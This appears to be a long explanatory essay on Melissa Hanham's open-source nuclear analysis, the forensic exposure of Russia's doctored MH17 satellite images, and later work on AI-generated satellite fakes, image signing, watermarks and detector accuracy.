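# Melissa Hanham on faked satellite imagery and arms-control verification

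## Satellite images as evidence, and the doctored images of 2014

Melissa Hanham is an analyst who studies nuclear and missile programmes using open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is evidence that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images, photographs, video and social-media posts. She focuses on using it to monitor arms-control agreements, according to the Carnegie Endowment's biographical page, *Melissa Hanham*. In the mid-2010s she worked with Jeffrey Lewis, Catherine Dill and David Schmerler at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, in California. By March 2020 she was deputy director of Open Nuclear Network, a new programme of the non-profit One Earth Future that was about to open an office in Vienna. Its staff planned to gather open-source data on a platform called Datayo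 and write briefs for decision makers, according to Open Nuclear Network's *OEF Nuclear Programme Provides Perspective on Risk Reduction Methods* (2020). They also hoped to build a circle of trusted contacts who could help calm a nuclear crisis.

Arms-control verification means checking whether states keep their commitments on weapons, and for decades governments did nearly all of it. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting strategic weapons in 1972, each side relied on "national technical means", chiefly spy satellites, to count the other's missiles. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. This arrangement suits two governments that both have satellites, but everyone else has to trust what those governments say, because a state that publishes its sharpest images reveals how good its cameras are.

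Dutch prosecutors encountered this secrecy when they investigated the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. The United States told them it had detected a missile launch about six kilometres south of the town of Snizhne, but it handed over no images, as the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation of satellite data* explains. The prosecutors got a written statement, and one of their colleagues got permission to read some of the secret material behind it.

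Commercial satellite images let outsiders check a government's claims. Companies sell the images to almost any buyer, and Google Earth displays many older ones for free. If a government says a launcher was in a particular field on a particular morning, a researcher with a modest budget can look for another image of that field. Analysts call this open-source verification when they use it to check a state's commitments on weapons. Coverage has gaps because a satellite records only 10 to 30 per cent of the time, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service, many satellites pass over the same places at about the same hour, and clouds get in the way. The reseller that the Dutch investigators approached had no image of the suspected launch site from the day of the crash, and clouds had spoiled the images from the next two days.

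Although MH17 was a criminal case with no treaty at stake, Hanham and her colleagues faced the same task as in any open-source verification. A state had published satellite images to support a claim, and people outside government had to work out whether to believe them.

### The Russian briefing

The aircraft was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014 when a missile hit it over territory held by Russian-backed separatists, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later, Lieutenant-General Andrei Kartapolov, deputy chief of the Russian general staff, blamed Ukraine at a press briefing in Moscow and showed six satellite images.

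Four of the images together suggested that a Ukrainian crew had driven out, fired a missile and left. The first, dated 14 July, showed a Buk, a tracked vehicle that fires surface-to-air missiles, parked at a Ukrainian base near Donetsk called A-1428. The second, stamped 11:32 on 17 July, showed the same yard with the Buk gone. The third, stamped with the same time, showed two Buks in a field south of the village of Zaroshchenske, within range of the airliner's route. The fourth, dated 18 July, showed that field empty.

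Most of the later argument was about the two images from 17 July. Hanham's group called the picture of the base the "Cloud" slide, because cloud covers its left and right edges. They called the picture of the field the "Two Buks" slide.

### Bellingcat's analysis of 2015

Bellingcat, a group of citizen investigators who work from open sources, published the first detailed test of the images in May 2015, titled *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense*. The report combined two very different kinds of evidence, and much of the dispute that followed arose because people treated them as one.

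Part of Bellingcat's analysis was image forensics, the search for traces of alteration in an image file. The files' metadata showed that someone had processed both slides in Adobe Photoshop CS5, shrunk them to 900 by 600 pixels and saved them at 75 per cent quality. That proves little, since anyone adding labels to a slide might do the same. Bellingcat then used a free website, FotoForensics, to run error level analysis on the images.

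Error level analysis relies on how JPEG compresses pictures. The encoder divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the numbers in that description. This rounding, called quantization, discards detail, and repeated saving generally discards more. The analyst resaves the picture at a known quality and maps how much each part changes. A patch from another file has been through a different series of saves, so it may change by a different amount and stand out on the map.

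Unfortunately, innocent things stand out as well. Smooth areas change little and hard edges change a lot, whatever their history, so someone has to decide which differences matter. Bellingcat put the odd reading of the left-hand cloud down to overexposure and called it innocuous. The right-hand cloud had crisp edges and should, the team argued, have matched the ground beside it. It did not, while a similar cloud from Google Earth did match its surroundings, and on the strength of that comparison Bellingcat thought it highly likely that someone had added the right-hand cloud. (The summary a few pages later has clouds added on both sides.)

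Specialists objected to Bellingcat's findings. Parry (2016) recounts in *‘Fraud’ Alleged in NYT’s MH-17 Report* that Neal Krawetz, who founded FotoForensics, rejected the conclusions Bellingcat had drawn from his tool. Parry was a fierce critic of Western accounts of the crash, but such critics were not the only ones to complain. Marco Langbroek, a Dutch satellite tracker who had testified on MH17 before the Dutch parliament, also thought the forensic specialists were competent and should be heard.

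Bellingcat's other evidence was much better and needed no special software. The team compared the ministry's images of the base with dated ones on Google Earth. One vehicle in the yard was leaking something, presumably oil. The ground beside it was clean on 30 May. The ministry's "14 July" image shows a small pool there and its "17 July" image a bigger one, but by 19 June the pool on Google Earth was already bigger than either. Vegetation around the yard also suggested that the ministry's images were older than claimed. Bellingcat dated the Cloud slide's image to between 1 and 18 June, a month or more before the crash. It dated the Two Buks slide's image to before 15 July, because the image shows patches of dark soil that had turned pale by 16 July.

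### What Tungstène found

Hanham's group took on the forensic analysis of the images. Critics had said that a proper analysis needed the kind of software that police and intelligence agencies use, and the James Martin Center had a licence for one such package, Tungstène. It had bought Tungstène to examine North Korean propaganda photographs, according to a New York Times report carried by the Malay Mail (2016). In July 2016 Dill, Lewis and colleagues (2016) published their results filter by filter on the blog Arms Control Wonk, so that other Tungstène users could repeat the work.

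Several of the filters analyze compression, including Q3, which maps how coarsely the encoder rounded each region, and Cobalt, which maps the information lost in saving, much as error level analysis does. The Chrome filter analyzes noise, the fine random grain that a sensor leaves in a picture. A single exposure should have a fairly consistent grain, while material from elsewhere has its own grain or none at all. The Clone filter searches for identical pixels, because copying and pasting produces large exact matches that are rare in a photograph of real ground.

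On the Cloud slide, the compression filters split the picture into three regions: the left cloud, the right cloud and the ground between them. The left cloud came out in Q3 as a block of solid colour, which suggested a digital artefact, and its noise was unlike anything else in the frame. The right cloud differed less, but Clone detected many identical pixels in it, in a striped pattern. The authors noted that very white pixels may simply resemble one another, but said they would not expect this result in an unaltered image. They judged that someone had "almost certainly" altered or added the left cloud and had more than likely altered the right one. The only motive they could think of was the one Bellingcat had suggested, to cover ground that would have given away the date.

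The results for the Two Buks slide were stranger. In the Chrome filter, the labels and boxes that the ministry had openly added showed up dark red. The two launchers and a third vehicle showed up in roughly the same way, looking more like the labels than the field around them. In another filter, the vehicles appeared sharper than their surroundings. But in the slide's inset boxes, which enlarged the same launchers, the launchers looked untouched, while Clone showed suspicious repetition in the soil around them. Dill and colleagues suggested that someone might have pasted a genuine picture of two Buks from another image into this one, then patched the ground in the enlargement to match. They also allowed that someone might only have sharpened launchers that were really there.

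They said they could not choose between these explanations. The ministry had released small, heavily compressed copies, and the Clone result came from a tiny part of a very poor image. "It's hard to be certain about what they have done," Lewis told the New York Times. The authors drew a narrower conclusion. One slide was meant to show the launchers, and the other depended on its date, which the clouds may have hidden. Because the alterations affected those details, they judged each slide "so heavily manipulated that it lacks any credibility as evidence". They asked Russia to give the original files to the international team investigating the crash, since the files would help to prove Russia's account if it was true. The defence ministry told the newspaper that it would need three days to respond.

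This partly answered Bellingcat's critics. The new tests examined noise and cloned pixels rather than compression, so they did more than repeat the old test with more expensive software. But the two groups disagreed on the details. Dill and colleagues trusted the left cloud least, while Bellingcat's team had explained it away. The groups were also not entirely separate. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group noted that a news release for Bellingcat's second-anniversary report included the Tungstène verdict. That report also said that photographs of a Buk on the road in eastern Ukraine, which Paris Match had published and Bellingcat relied on, were genuine.

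Krawetz was unconvinced and tweeted that "this 'report' is outright fraud". Parry took this as aimed at the Middlebury researchers, though Krawetz may have meant Bellingcat's anniversary report. In a blog post that a reader quoted beneath Parry's article, Krawetz argued that running the same low-quality files through another tool leads to the same mistakes. That is a fair point, since no filter can make up for the quality of the files. Parry also quoted Tungstène's designer, Roger Cozien, who had warned that the anomalies it finds are sometimes accidental effects of the camera or of saving the file, and that the operator has to tell these from deliberate changes. Still, "fraud" seems unwarranted, at least for the Middlebury paper, which set out innocent explanations and asked for better files.

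### Orbits, weather and a second picture

Langbroek had already examined the Two Buks slide in another way, by asking which satellite could have taken the picture and what would have been in its view. He could do this because the slide gave a place and a time, and people who track imaging satellites know their orbits.

Langbroek (2016) found one candidate, the Russian satellite Resurs-P1, which passed about 281 kilometres to the west of the field at the stated minute. It would have been at most 57.5 degrees above the horizon, so its image should have shown part of the launchers' western sides. He built a simple block model of a Buk, 9.9 metres long, 3.3 wide and 3.8 high, and rendered it from that angle. The vehicles in the Russian picture appeared to have been photographed from closer to directly overhead. Their shadows also fell in slightly the wrong direction for the position of the sun.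 When people on Twitter objected that the satellite might have taken the picture a little earlier in its pass, he ran the model again for an elevation of 45 degrees, and the fit was no better.

Langbroek was uneasy about publishing this and repeated that he was not a professional photo interpreter. At 57.5 degrees, the visible side of a vehicle 3.8 metres high covers a little over two metres on the ground. Resurs-P1 has a resolution of one metre, so the argument depends on two or three pixels in a picture that someone may have resampled. The test is still valuable because it doesn't rely on compression or noise, and so doesn't share the weaknesses of the other two analyses. He also checked the ministry's "14 July" picture of the base against Google Earth, and agreed with Bellingcat that it dated from before 2 July. The same method counted against Russia's claim that images published by Ukraine's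 security service came from an American spy satellite, because their times matched passes of three satellites belonging to DigitalGlobe, a company that sells its pictures.

By then, Bellingcat had settled the question of the base, A-1428, with a DigitalGlobe image bought with readers' donations and taken at 11:08 local time on 17 July 2014. The ministry had not specified the time zone for its own image, but under either possible zone the two were taken no more than 36 minutes apart. Bellingcat's *Comparison of Digital Globe 17 July Satellite Imagery* (2015) sets them side by side. The purchased image shows the Buk launcher in its usual place, and of all the images Bellingcat assembled from 30 May to 27 July, only the ministry's lacks it. The ministry's image also shows worn grass that matches an image from 30 May and had gone by July.

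Dutch prosecutors, who had better access to imagery, reached the same result. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Alternative scenarios* (2020), they obtained a separate 17 July image of the base from the European Space Agency, and it also showed the Buk. The Buk was a wreck that sat in the same spot, with its upper part turned to the same 45-degree angle, in every image they checked from the period between 30 May and 3 September. Close-up photographs showed rust on its tracks. Ukrainian troops had abandoned the base in early July.

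The prosecutors had also been asking Russia for the original files since October 2015. In March 2020, a week before the trial opened, Russia replied that it had not kept the images of the field near Zaroshchenske because cloud had covered up to 90 per cent of the 17 July image and more than 90 per cent of the 18 July one. General Kartapolov had presented clear views of the field for those same two dates. The Dutch weather institute confirmed heavy cloud there on the 18th and concluded that the picture must come from another day. In November 2022 a court in The Hague found that a Russian-made Buk missile had brought down the aircraft, as NL Times' *Court* (2022) reported.

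A state had shown the public false satellite evidence, and outsiders had caught it within a year. An editing program and some older pictures were enough to make the slides, without generative AI. Outsiders could detect the false dates because there were independent pictures of the same yard. There was no second picture of the field near Zaroshchenske on 17 July, and it is still unknown whether someone pasted the two launchers in or only sharpened them.

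## Hanham's warnings as fake images became easier to make, 2017 to 2022

In the years after the MH17 briefing, AI did much of the work of faking images and made it easier to produce deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings that AI has generated or altered to seem real. Hanham wrote during this period about the mistakes open-source analysts can make. Her 2020 article with Jaewoo Shin and the cases in her 2022 workbook warn about haste, misreading and propaganda, but none of them is about deepfakes. Other people described how a deepfake might mislead a government, though Hanham's cases help explain why an analyst might pass one on.

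### Accurate, fast and newsworthy

In 2017 North Korea released photographs of a round silver object, supposedly a nuclear warhead. Hanham wanted to know whether it was credible, and whether it was small and light enough to fit several of the country's missiles. She estimated its size from Kim Jong Un's height, the missile in the background and pictures of the room from several angles, and she examined the wires and panels on its surface. She kept the measurements to herself. Hanham and Shin (2020), in *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence*, worry that publishing the details of such work could help someone design a weapon, and that publishing the analysis could lend credibility to a propaganda campaign.

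Image forensics could not have settled this case. If the object was a model, the photograph was still genuine, and a program such as Tungstène would correctly have detected no manipulation. Publishing careful measurements would also have suggested to readers that the object was worth measuring. Publishing a long study of a deepfake carries the same risk, although Hanham and Shin do not make that comparison.

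Shin was an analyst at Open Nuclear Network, which aimed to reduce the risk that someone would use nuclear weapons because of "error, uncertainty, or misdirection". Most of the article is about ordinary working conditions. In July 2019 the network and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organisation, held a workshop in Boulder, Colorado, for analysts, journalists and satellite companies. Hanham and Shin report that analysts felt pressure to be "accurate, fast, and newsworthy", and that these aims can conflict. The participants knew that one person's bad decision could hurt everyone's reputation. Few of them had the time or money to arrange for organisations to review each other's work.

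In January 2020 the workshop's organisers published their own account, Open Nuclear Network's *The Gray Spectrum*. "Trust is becoming a scarce and volatile commodity," they wrote. They repeated a warning from a 1987 report to the US Congress that someone could misread a commercial satellite image and cause a crisis. In one of their examples, an analyst obtained a satellite image two days after the 2011 tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant. It showed damage far worse than the official evacuation zone implied. She thought she might be the only person who had the image, and she had four hours to decide what to do. She sent it to contacts in governments and non-governmental organisations instead of publishing it.

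The Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 analysts and 8 journalists. One interviewee worried that the public would lose confidence in the field if it made too many early mistakes, and that as a result "we will lose this as a tool".

In response, Open Nuclear Network decided to slow down a little. Hanham and Shin describe plans for internal peer review and for red teaming, in which people, including trusted outsiders, try to disprove a conclusion before it is published. The network would also have a procedure for handling disagreements among staff and would correct errors quickly and publicly.

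Hanham and Shin do not say that any of this would catch a fake. It probably would help, since a colleague who did not find the picture is less excited by it and more likely to ask where it came from. But reviewers who all look at the same forged file may agree that it is genuine. In the MH17 case, other pictures of the base were more useful than further scrutiny of the Russian one. Review also takes time, and a forger can release a fake when analysts have the least time to check it. By November 2022, other authors at the network had addressed deliberate deception directly. Open Nuclear Network's *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warned that such deception could compromise open-source nuclear analysis and reviewed tools for judging whether data is credible.

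### How AI makes a false landscape

In 2021, Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and his colleagues published the best-known early study of AI-made satellite images. They were interested in what they called "location spoofing", which did not have to involve AI. GIJN's *Deepfake Geography* gives two of their examples, fake images supposedly showing a fire in New York's Central Park and the coloured lights of Diwali across India from space. The researchers used a generative adversarial network for their experiment.

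Such a network has two parts, which its makers train against each other. The generator produces images. The discriminator receives a mixture of real images and the generator's, and estimates the probability that each one is real. In the standard version, D(x) is the discriminator's estimate for a real image x, and G(z) is the image that the generator makes from a random input z. Both parts work on the same quantity:

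average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

This number is larger when the discriminator gives real images high scores and generated ones low scores. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the number and the generator to lower it. Ideally, the generator improves until the discriminator does no better than chance. Training rewards images for resembling real ones but doesn't check whether the places they show exist.

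A forger usually wants a picture of a particular place, so random input is not enough. Zhao's team used CycleGAN, a variant that can start from a street map. One generator turns the map into a satellite image, and another turns satellite images back into maps. The training penalises them if the map changes in the round trip, which keeps the roads and blocks roughly where they were. Feedback from a discriminator trains the first generator to produce believable roofs, trees and shadows. The method does not need a matching map and photograph of each place, so it can learn the look of one city and apply it to the map of another.

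The researchers took the street plan of Tacoma, in Washington State, and added invented buildings to make it look like two other cities. The version based on nearby Seattle had low buildings and greenery, and the version based on Beijing had taller buildings with dark shadows.

Freethink's *Can we stop “deepfake geography”?* explains that they then used their fakes to develop a detector. The Verge's *Deepfake satellite imagery poses a not-so-distant threat, warn geographers* reported that the detector could identify the fakes by their texture, contrast and colour, but that any such tool would need constant updating as generators improved. That caveat matters a lot here because the fakes came from the same method as the detector's training examples. The mapping site Geoawesome wrote in 2026 that a detector can learn the quirks of one generator and then fail on another. It argued that a small,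 plausible change with no obvious visual flaw is a better test.

Zhao's team did not test images of nuclear sites, where a forger would probably want to change only a small part of a real image. Evidence about a missile base may depend on one vehicle or one new tunnel entrance, and adding either would barely change the texture and colour of the whole scene. But nuclear analysts rarely rely on a single image. A new tunnel should leave a pile of excavated rock that grows from month to month, and a forger who omits the rock, or has it appear overnight, leaves evidence of the forgery. Whether specialists would notice is a separate question from whether software can tell fake images of Tacoma from real ones.

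Forgeries are also becoming easier to check against real images. Glaser (2023) noted in a June talk, *Deepfake Geospatial Information*, that new fleets of satellites could return to the same place in as little as 20 minutes. This makes it much more likely that somebody has a second picture, though the owner must be willing to sell it.

### Inventing a violation, or denying one

For her workbook *Setting Your Moral Compass*, Hanham (2022) interviewed 25 analysts and turned their dilemmas into six case studies, mostly with fictional names. One is about false evidence, in this case paperwork rather than images. An analyst tracking fuel shipments that break the sanctions on North Korea finds that the legal owner of a ship worth well over a million dollars is a 72-year-old man in a one-room house in a Cambodian village. In the real case behind the story, the analysts took their doubts to a large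 news organisation, whose local reporter found the man. He said he did not know anyone had bought a ship in his name. Had the analysts trusted the records, they would have accused the wrong person and perhaps protected the smugglers.

A fake satellite image could do the same to a state. Jaclyn Kerr, a researcher at the US National Defense University, described the general danger in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment* in 2021. Kerr wrote that a party to an arms-control agreement, or an outsider who wants it to fail, might aim falsified technical data at negotiators and the institutions that check compliance, or aim disinformation at the public, whose support an agreement also needs. Suppose a forger adds launchers to an image of a base that a country has promised to close. If legislators in the other country believe the image, they may refuse to ratify the treaty. Inspectors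 might show that the base is empty, but perhaps only after the vote.

An accusation of this kind came in October 2022, when Russia said that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Polina Sinovets, whose article the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) introduced, argues that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation in the campaign and risked a war between Russia and NATO. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent inspectors to the sites in question, and they found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. They could go because Ukraine invited them, but a country that has something to hide or resents the accusation might refuse.

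Fakes can also protect a state that really has broken its promises. When people know that convincing fakes exist, a guilty party can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend". The Verge applied the idea to satellite images of the camps in which China has detained Uyghurs, which China could call fake once fake landscapes are common. A state can use this defense without making any fakes, as long as it persuades an audience that wants a reason to doubt. It may be trying to prevent a sanction, an inspection or a vote of condemnation.

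States were denying things successfully long before AI, and social media had already made denial quicker. After the Syrian government attacked its own people with chemical weapons on 4 April 2017, a website friendly to the government called the attack a staged provocation within hours. Pro-Kremlin sites promoted the story, and it spread through the American far right under the hashtag #SyriaHoax, as the Stanley Foundation's *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2019) recounts. Some of Donald Trump's supporters took it up and opposed his missile strikes on Syria. The denial caused confusion but did not stop the strikes.

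Recordings, by contrast, used to be quite hard to dismiss. One person interviewed for *Feeling the Burden* had helped authenticate cockpit recordings of Russian and Syrian pilots bombing hospitals in Syria. The team compared the recordings with maps and other evidence, and the interviewee felt that Russia now faced proof it could not "deflect like they used to". AI that imitates voices weakens a recording as evidence, but much less so if the recording matches flight paths, damage on the ground and the times of the attacks, because anyone who calls it fake must also explain why all of those agree.

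Sometimes there is no image to dispute because no company will sell one. In another of Hanham's cases, an invented country called "Dovinda" has powerful friends and an undeclared nuclear arsenal. A consultant tries to buy pictures of its main nuclear complex, but one company after another refuses. He finally gets some from a Chinese company, and they show deep excavation beside the reactor. Hanham uses the case to ask whether analysts should hold friendly and hostile countries to the same standard. The liar's dividend would also be largest in a case like this, because "Dovinda" could call the image a fabrication and the consultant, with a single foreign supplier and no second picture, would have trouble proving otherwise.

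### Fakes in a crisis

In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, apparently read a false news story in which Israel threatened his country with nuclear weapons. He replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The forgery was only text, and no fighting followed, but it got a nuclear threat out of a serving minister. The Stanley Foundation discussed the episode at a roundtable in October 2017 on how false information might affect a nuclear crisis. (Hanham is not on its list of participants.)

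The roundtable's organisers noted that a leader might have four minutes or less to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They thought false information was more likely to matter earlier, in the days, weeks or years when the leader and a few advisers form their view of the enemy, but they were not sure it would matter much at all. The large powers have their own satellites and intelligence services, so open-source work is less important to them than to the public. A fake would therefore be most likely to deceive a government without those resources, or a public that pushes its government to act before anyone has checked.

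In 2022, during the war in Ukraine, someone hacked the website of the television channel Ukraine-24 and posted a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy urging surrender. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (2025) includes the case. The video's obvious aim was to make Ukrainian soldiers stop fighting, but they continued. Zelenskyy was alive, free and able to contradict the video, whereas a faked image of a missile base has no supposed speaker who could do the same.

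During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, AI-made satellite images spread widely on social media, along with false footage of strikes and an audio clip in which a Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. Herbert Lin, who had co-chaired the 2017 roundtable, later wrote three hypothetical scenarios in which AI contaminates intelligence and confuses the signals that nuclear states send each other. Erin Dumbacher worried in *Foreign Affairs* about deepfakes arriving while automated early-warning systems are in use, a combination that could lead to fatal mistakes, according to Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat*.

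The case in Hanham's workbook that comes closest to the problem of fake images begins with a genuine one. Two graduate students, Olivia and Jungho, are watching North Korea in the summer of 2017. The American president has promised "fire and fury", and there are rumours of a pre-emptive strike. In the image, Jungho sees new dark objects on an airstrip at Pyongyang's airport. They may be preparations for a missile launch, or just containers that builders have left out. No other company has an image from that day, and Jungho expects rival groups to publish within hours.

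If the dark objects were fake, the forger would have had very little to draw, because at the image's resolution of 70 centimetres an object ten metres long is only about 14 pixels from end to end. The students would still have a single image, rivals and the temptation to publish first. If they published, journalists would repeat the claim, and a president already looking for a reason to strike might cite it, even if military satellites showed an empty airstrip. Hanham does not take the case in this direction, but her suggested precautions would still help. The students could consult their professor, wait for another image, state the limits of the one they have, or show it to a few trusted people before publishing.

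North Korea did fire a Hwasong-12 missile from the airport, on 29 August 2017, and it flew over the Japanese island of Hokkaido. The analyst Hanham based the story on had decided not to publish, and someone else did shortly afterwards.

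## Ways to authenticate satellite images, 2023 to 2026

Hanham's proposals, such as red teaming and waiting for another image, concern how analysts work. In the MH17 case, her group also asked Russia for the original files, but a ministry with something to hide will refuse such a request. Engineers have since worked on ways to check an image without the cooperation of whoever released it.

### Signing an image

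A digital signature shows who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The signer runs the file through a hash function, which condenses it into a short string, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. The signer then encrypts the string with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone with the signer's public key can decrypt the string, hash the file they received and check whether the two strings match.

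*On Trusting Third-party Satellite Data*, a 2022 design by Crosby and Brenning from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, proposes signing a satellite image almost as soon as the sensor turns light into numbers. A computer on the satellite then packages the numbers, a radio link sends them to the ground, another computer processes them, and the company delivers the result to its customer. The design calls for signing early because attacks get easier the closer the image comes to the user. Without that signature, an intruder at the ground station could swap the picture, and the customer would have no way of knowing.

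A sealed device on the satellite would sign each image. It would have its own clock and sensors for position and orientation, so that it could sign the time, place and camera direction along with the picture. The motion readings would also help show that the device was in space rather than on the ground. Each image would carry the hash of the one before it, which would expose a missing image in a series. Sandia planned to fly a prototype on the International Space Station in early 2023.

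Most people can't use a raw image, though, until somebody corrects its brightness and fits it to a map, and any such change breaks the original signature. The device could make the corrections before it signs the image. Otherwise, a company the user trusts has to make them later and vouch for the result.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for recording later changes in a record called a manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes a manifest as containing assertions, which are statements about such things as the capture device and the edits. Software combines these into a "claim" and signs it. Suppose a satellite company delivers a signed image to a newspaper, and an editor crops it to a missile base and adds an arrow. Software that follows the standard would check the company's signature, add the crop and the arrow to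 the history, and sign the new version for the newspaper. Readers could then check the whole chain. Simon's *Reuters and Canon Deploy Verifiable Photo Newswire* reports that the two companies have demonstrated the publisher's part of this process with news photographs, using a modified prototype camera.

A screenshot loses the manifest because it copies only the colours on the screen into a new file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that re-encoding a picture also removes the manifest, as do most uploads. An image on social media without a manifest may therefore be genuine.

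*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that valid provenance does not make the content true, and that readers still have to decide whether they trust the signer. If Russia's defence ministry had signed its MH17 slides, for example, an intact manifest would have shown only that the slides came from the ministry, which nobody doubted.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticizes a more technical aspect of the standard, which is meant to detect tampering with the credentials and most of the file but lets the signer exclude some of the file's bits from protection. The paper argues that a change to any bit, including other metadata, should trigger an alarm. This matters for satellite images because their date and coordinates are often stored as metadata. A careful signer would have to repeat them inside the credentials.

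The European Space Agency runs the most open system of this kind, for the Sentinel satellites of the European Union's Copernicus programme. ESA's *Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem Traceability Service ICD* (2024) describes signed records of when a service created, copied, deleted or retired each image product. Each record includes the product's hash, and anyone can compare a file with it without opening an account. A cropped copy in a newspaper won't match, so a doubtful reader has to download the original, which is free. The sharpest Sentinel-2 images have a resolution of ten metres, which is enough to show a field of missile silos under construction, as a Sentinel image in Glaser's 2023 talk did, but a Buk launcher would fill about one pixel.

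Commercial companies sell the sharper images, but there is little evidence that they sign them. Capella Space, which sells radar images, supplies a list of hashes with every order. Its page *Digital signature digest file* explains the list but, despite the title, describes no signature. The hashes will reveal a damaged download, but making a hash takes no secret key, so an intruder who replaces the image before delivery may be able to replace the list too. Commercial satellite operators that advertise C2PA credentials on their images are hard to find, although some may well sign files for particular customers without saying so.

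ESA backs a demonstration project called SITH, which would let each organisation that handles an image check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. Churchyard's *Testbed-20* (2025) reports on a test by the Open Geospatial Consortium, a standards body for map data, that got two systems for certifying data to accept each other's certificates.

Crosby and Brenning suggest that an independent organisation, such as a standards laboratory, build and maintain the signing device, because an operator that holds its own keys can sign anything. For a dispute between the United States and Russia, finding a laboratory that both governments trust would probably be harder than the cryptography.

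### Watermarks, and which images to mark

A watermark is in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID, a hidden watermark for AI-generated images, uses two neural networks trained together. One changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and the other learns to recognise the resulting pattern. The training includes cropping, compression and other common edits, so the pattern usually survives them.

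In July 2026, Google defended a new image generator in Google Earth by saying that every picture it made carried a SynthID watermark and that Google's chatbot, Gemini, would flag it, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). A detected watermark is good evidence that a Google model made or altered the image. Failing to find one proves very little, because a forger can use another company's model or download Stable Diffusion and run it without a watermark. A generated launcher pasted into a large genuine image might also carry over too little of the watermark to detect.

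Glaser, a physicist at Princeton University, had raised this problem in his 2023 talk. He wrote on one slide that watermarking synthetic media was "easy" but did not deal with some of the main worries about misinformation. He asked whether to mark synthetic images, authentic ones or both, and answered that ideally all authentic media would carry a mark, though this would be harder for some types than others. He wanted marks that resist manipulation, work for every kind of media and let people keep the source's identity private.

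Glaser's preference for marking genuine images makes sense because satellite companies want customers to believe their images, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Marking fakes would require cooperation from the people who make them, or at least from the companies whose tools they use. Satellite images should also be among the easier types to mark, since satellites have far fewer owners than phones do.

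Marking genuine images has two drawbacks. Archives contain decades of unmarked images, including the Google Earth pictures that exposed the Russian slides. And if people come to expect a mark, a guilty government can dismiss a genuine image that lacks one, which is another example of the liar's dividend. Marking both genuine and fake images would still leave the old images unmarked, along with forgeries by people who don't cooperate.

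### What detectors can do

When an image has no signature and no watermark, an analyst can use software to check whether it looks generated. Such software often scores very well in published tests. *TerraDiT* (2026), a paper about a new generator of satellite images, tested how easily a detector could recognise the output of several models. The researchers mixed generated and real images, trained a tiny network on 80 per cent of them and tested it on 15 per cent. For SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, the detector scored between about 93 and 99 on four sets of images. It had just one layer for finding patterns, so SDXL must leave fairly obvious traces in its satellite images.

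But the detector had trained on SDXL's images, and a forger is unlikely to supply training examples. *GDD* (2026), a dataset built for this problem, contains images from eight generators, some general-purpose and others specialised in overhead imagery. It covers a wide range because detectors often fail on unfamiliar generators. *Deepfake Geography: Detecting AI-Generated Satellite Images* (2025) used about 134,000 images and found it important for a detector to relate distant parts of an image to each other. Satellite images have no faces or hands to check for errors, but a texture repeated across the frame may reveal a fake.

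Many commercial detectors are designed for faces. In *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments*, anlen and Wojciak (2026), of the human-rights group WITNESS, report that when forensic teams examined a manipulated video of the June 2025 bombing of Evin prison in Tehran, several of the most advanced tools relied on having people in the shot. They note that some newer tools for satellite images divide a picture into patches and look for terrain that doesn't fit. Geoawesome warns that cropping or recompressing a file may remove the clues that even these tools need.

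A good score can also mislead because fakes are rare. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 images, of which 10 are fake. The detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine images. On average, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fake images | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 990 genuine images | 49.5 | 940.5 |

The detector flags 59 images, and only 9.5 of them are fake, or about 16 per cent. In general, if p is the share of fakes, s the share of fakes caught and f the share of genuine images wrongly flagged, then

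share of flagged images that are fake = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Cutting false alarms from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent would raise the share of flagged images that are fake to about 66 per cent. If a new generator halved the catch rate to 47.5 per cent, with false alarms still at 5 per cent, that share would fall to about 9 per cent. It depends just as much on how many of the images being checked are fake. If half are, which is plausible for pictures from an anonymous account during a war, 95 per cent of the images the original detector flags would be fake.

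Detectors are therefore useful for deciding which images to examine first, but treating their results as final is dangerous. Any government that wanted to deny what the 49 or 50 wrongly flagged genuine images show could cite the software's results.

Researchers who want to train software to recognise nuclear sites have few example images, and even fewer of secret sites. Glaser's group, from Princeton and the Berliner Hochschule für Technik, a university of applied sciences in Berlin, therefore made synthetic images. The group collected 202 images of 185 nuclear power plants and used them to adapt Stable Diffusion. One trial produced six variations on a single picture of the Neckarwestheim plant in Germany.

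A second method used a game engine to lay out an imaginary site, which let the researchers set the time of day, cloud cover, camera angle and amount of activity. They extracted the outlines from the engine's picture and gave them to the image generator as a guide, along with a sample of the visual style they wanted. They then put some of the engine's details back into the final image.

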